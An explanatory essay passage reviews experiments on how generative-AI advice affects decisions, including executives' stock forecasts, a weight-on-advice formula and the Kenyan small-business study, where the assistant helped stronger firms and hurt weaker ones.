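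The ideas developed with AI were still better on average, because the whole set of five was better. This is good for a company that wants more good ideas, but less reassuring for one that must commit to a single option. AI users may have made the choice without consulting the tool, so the result does not show that the tool chooses badly. One possible explanation is that people understand an idea less well when they have not worked it out themselves.

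### Forecasts and overconfidence

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives Nvidia's recent share price and asked what it would be in a month. Half could then consult ChatGPT, while the others discussed the share with their peers. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users were more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were less accurate than before. The people who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate.

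The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because all of them forecast the same price on the same date. Suppose the share costs $100, the peer groups forecast $102 and the ChatGPT users forecast $110. ChatGPT appears to have done harm if the price ends the month at $100 but to have helped if it ends at $112, even though the forecasts are the same in both cases. Hundreds of forecasts of a single price cannot average out the luck in it. An experiment with 30 shares over several months would be much more informative, even with fewer people.

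The rise in optimism and confidence does not depend on where the price ended up, but it may depend on the choice of share. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. ChatGPT might have encouraged less optimism about a company in decline.

Using a model does not always make people overconfident. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI wrote better proposals than those working alone without it, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. Confidence did not move in the same direction as performance in either of the two tasks, but the tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why confidence rose in one and fell in the other.

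People overrely on advice when they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. For a numerical forecast, researchers can calculate the weight from a person's first forecast, the advice and the final forecast:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If the baker expects to sell 100 loaves on Saturday, a model predicts 140 and the baker settles on 130, the weight is 0.75. Whether this is too much depends on how accurate both forecasts usually are. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination uses:

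best weight = (baker's typical error)² / ((baker's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²)

If the baker and the model both typically miss by 20 loaves, the best weight for the model's forecast is 0.5, and the baker has relied on the model too much. If the model typically misses by only 10, the best weight is 0.8, and the baker has relied on it slightly too little. The baker needs a record of past forecasts to know which case applies.

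*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure how much people rely on advice. Participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then forecast again. In one part, the advice appears automatically, so any revision shows how much weight people give it. In another, they must enter a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. Using both parts separates people who ignore a model's advice from people who never ask for it, two groups that an average over everyone with access to a model would combine.

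### What happened to small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured revenue and profit, which reflect business results more directly than ratings or one-month forecasts. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. They grouped the owners by gender and business performance, then randomly assigned owners within each group to receive either an AI assistant or a set of business training guides.

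The assistant ran on GPT-4 and worked over WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could reply with a number to learn more about one of them. The study compared this help with guides, though hardly anyone seems to have used the guides. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit, then combined these figures into one index.

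The latest version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no detectable average effect. After the assistant became available, average monthly profit was 25,987 Kenyan shillings in the group that had it and 25,699 in the group with guides. But the average conceals a difference between businesses that had been doing better or worse than the median beforehand:

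| | Effect of the assistant | How often chance would produce an effect this large |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | None detectable | 32% |
| Weaker businesses | Nearly 10% worse | Less than 1% |
| Stronger businesses | Possibly more than 15% better | 7% |
| Gap between stronger and weaker | More than 0.20 standard deviations | 1% |

The harm to the weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to the stronger ones. The owners reported all the figures themselves, and two months is too short to show whether either effect lasted.

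Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. The median owner sent eight or nine messages. Otis and colleagues conclude that the difference in results came from which suggestions the owners carried out. Among weaker businesses, 41% of owners who had guides instead of the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their changes. Access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points, but had no clear effect on it among stronger businesses. Owners of stronger businesses were more likely to pick suggestions that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

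The explanation is plausible, but discounts and advertising are not always bad choices. Among owners who received the guides, 55% of those with stronger businesses mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of those with weaker ones. A discount can bring in enough new customers to pay for itself, but it can also wipe out a thin margin. If a loaf costs $3 to make and sells for $4, a 10% discount cuts the baker's profit per loaf from $1 to $0.60, so the baker has to sell two-thirds more loaves to earn the same profit. A baker with a bigger margin would need a smaller increase.

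Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money to carry out good advice properly. Otis and colleagues randomised who received the assistant, but did not randomise the owners' judgement, savings or customers, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that the effects differed than for any explanation of why.

These results are the opposite of those from the shoe tasks, in which the weaker consultants gained the most. Consultants could hand in GPT-4's text almost unchanged, and graders liked it, whereas shop owners had to choose among suggestions, some of them unsuitable, and then put their choice into practice. Business-case scores are based on a model's written answer, so they are closer to the consultants' situation than to the shop owners'.

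### When advice is likely to help

These experiments suggest three conditions under which a model's advice improves a decision: the user can check the advice, the user knows relevant things the model does not, and results come back in time to correct a mistake. No experiment varied any of these conditions directly, so the support for them is uneven.

The case for checking model advice rests mainly on the results from the consultants. They did well when GPT-4's output was good as it stood, and badly when they had to compare it with the interviews to find the flaw. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and different people did them. A cleaner test would give everyone the same wrong advice and tell only half of them where to find the evidence against it.

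Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. In the Kenya study, researchers warned owners that the assistant could be wrong and encouraged them to consider which advice to follow, yet the weaker businesses still lost money compared with the group that had guides. The warning may have prevented larger losses, but every owner with the assistant received it, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. A more specific check would probably help more. For example, before offering a discount, an owner could work out how many extra sales it needs to pay for itself.

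Otis and colleagues' examples fit the idea that users need knowledge the model lacks. An owner knows how often the power fails and what customers ask for, so they can reject a suggestion that would suit a different shop. This is an inference from how owners described their changes, since the researchers did not randomly vary how much owners knew.

An experiment at Procter & Gamble supports the opposite case, in which the model has information the user lacks. Without AI, research and development staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff working alone tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical, and the experts rated them more highly. Because participants were randomly assigned, the tool probably caused this change. For Nvidia's share price, by contrast, neither ChatGPT nor the executives are likely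 to have had information about the next month that other investors lacked, so there was little useful knowledge to add.

There is least evidence on timely feedback. The consultants chose one brand and the executives forecast one price, so neither group had a chance to learn how far to trust the model. The Kenyan owners could watch their sales for weeks, but the weaker businesses still did worse over the period. Their owners may not have connected the fall in profit with the advice, because sales also vary with the season and the economy.

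The argument for feedback therefore rests mostly on logic. The baker needs many results to judge a model's forecasts, and gets about 50 a year from Saturday bread sales but only one every ten years from a lease.
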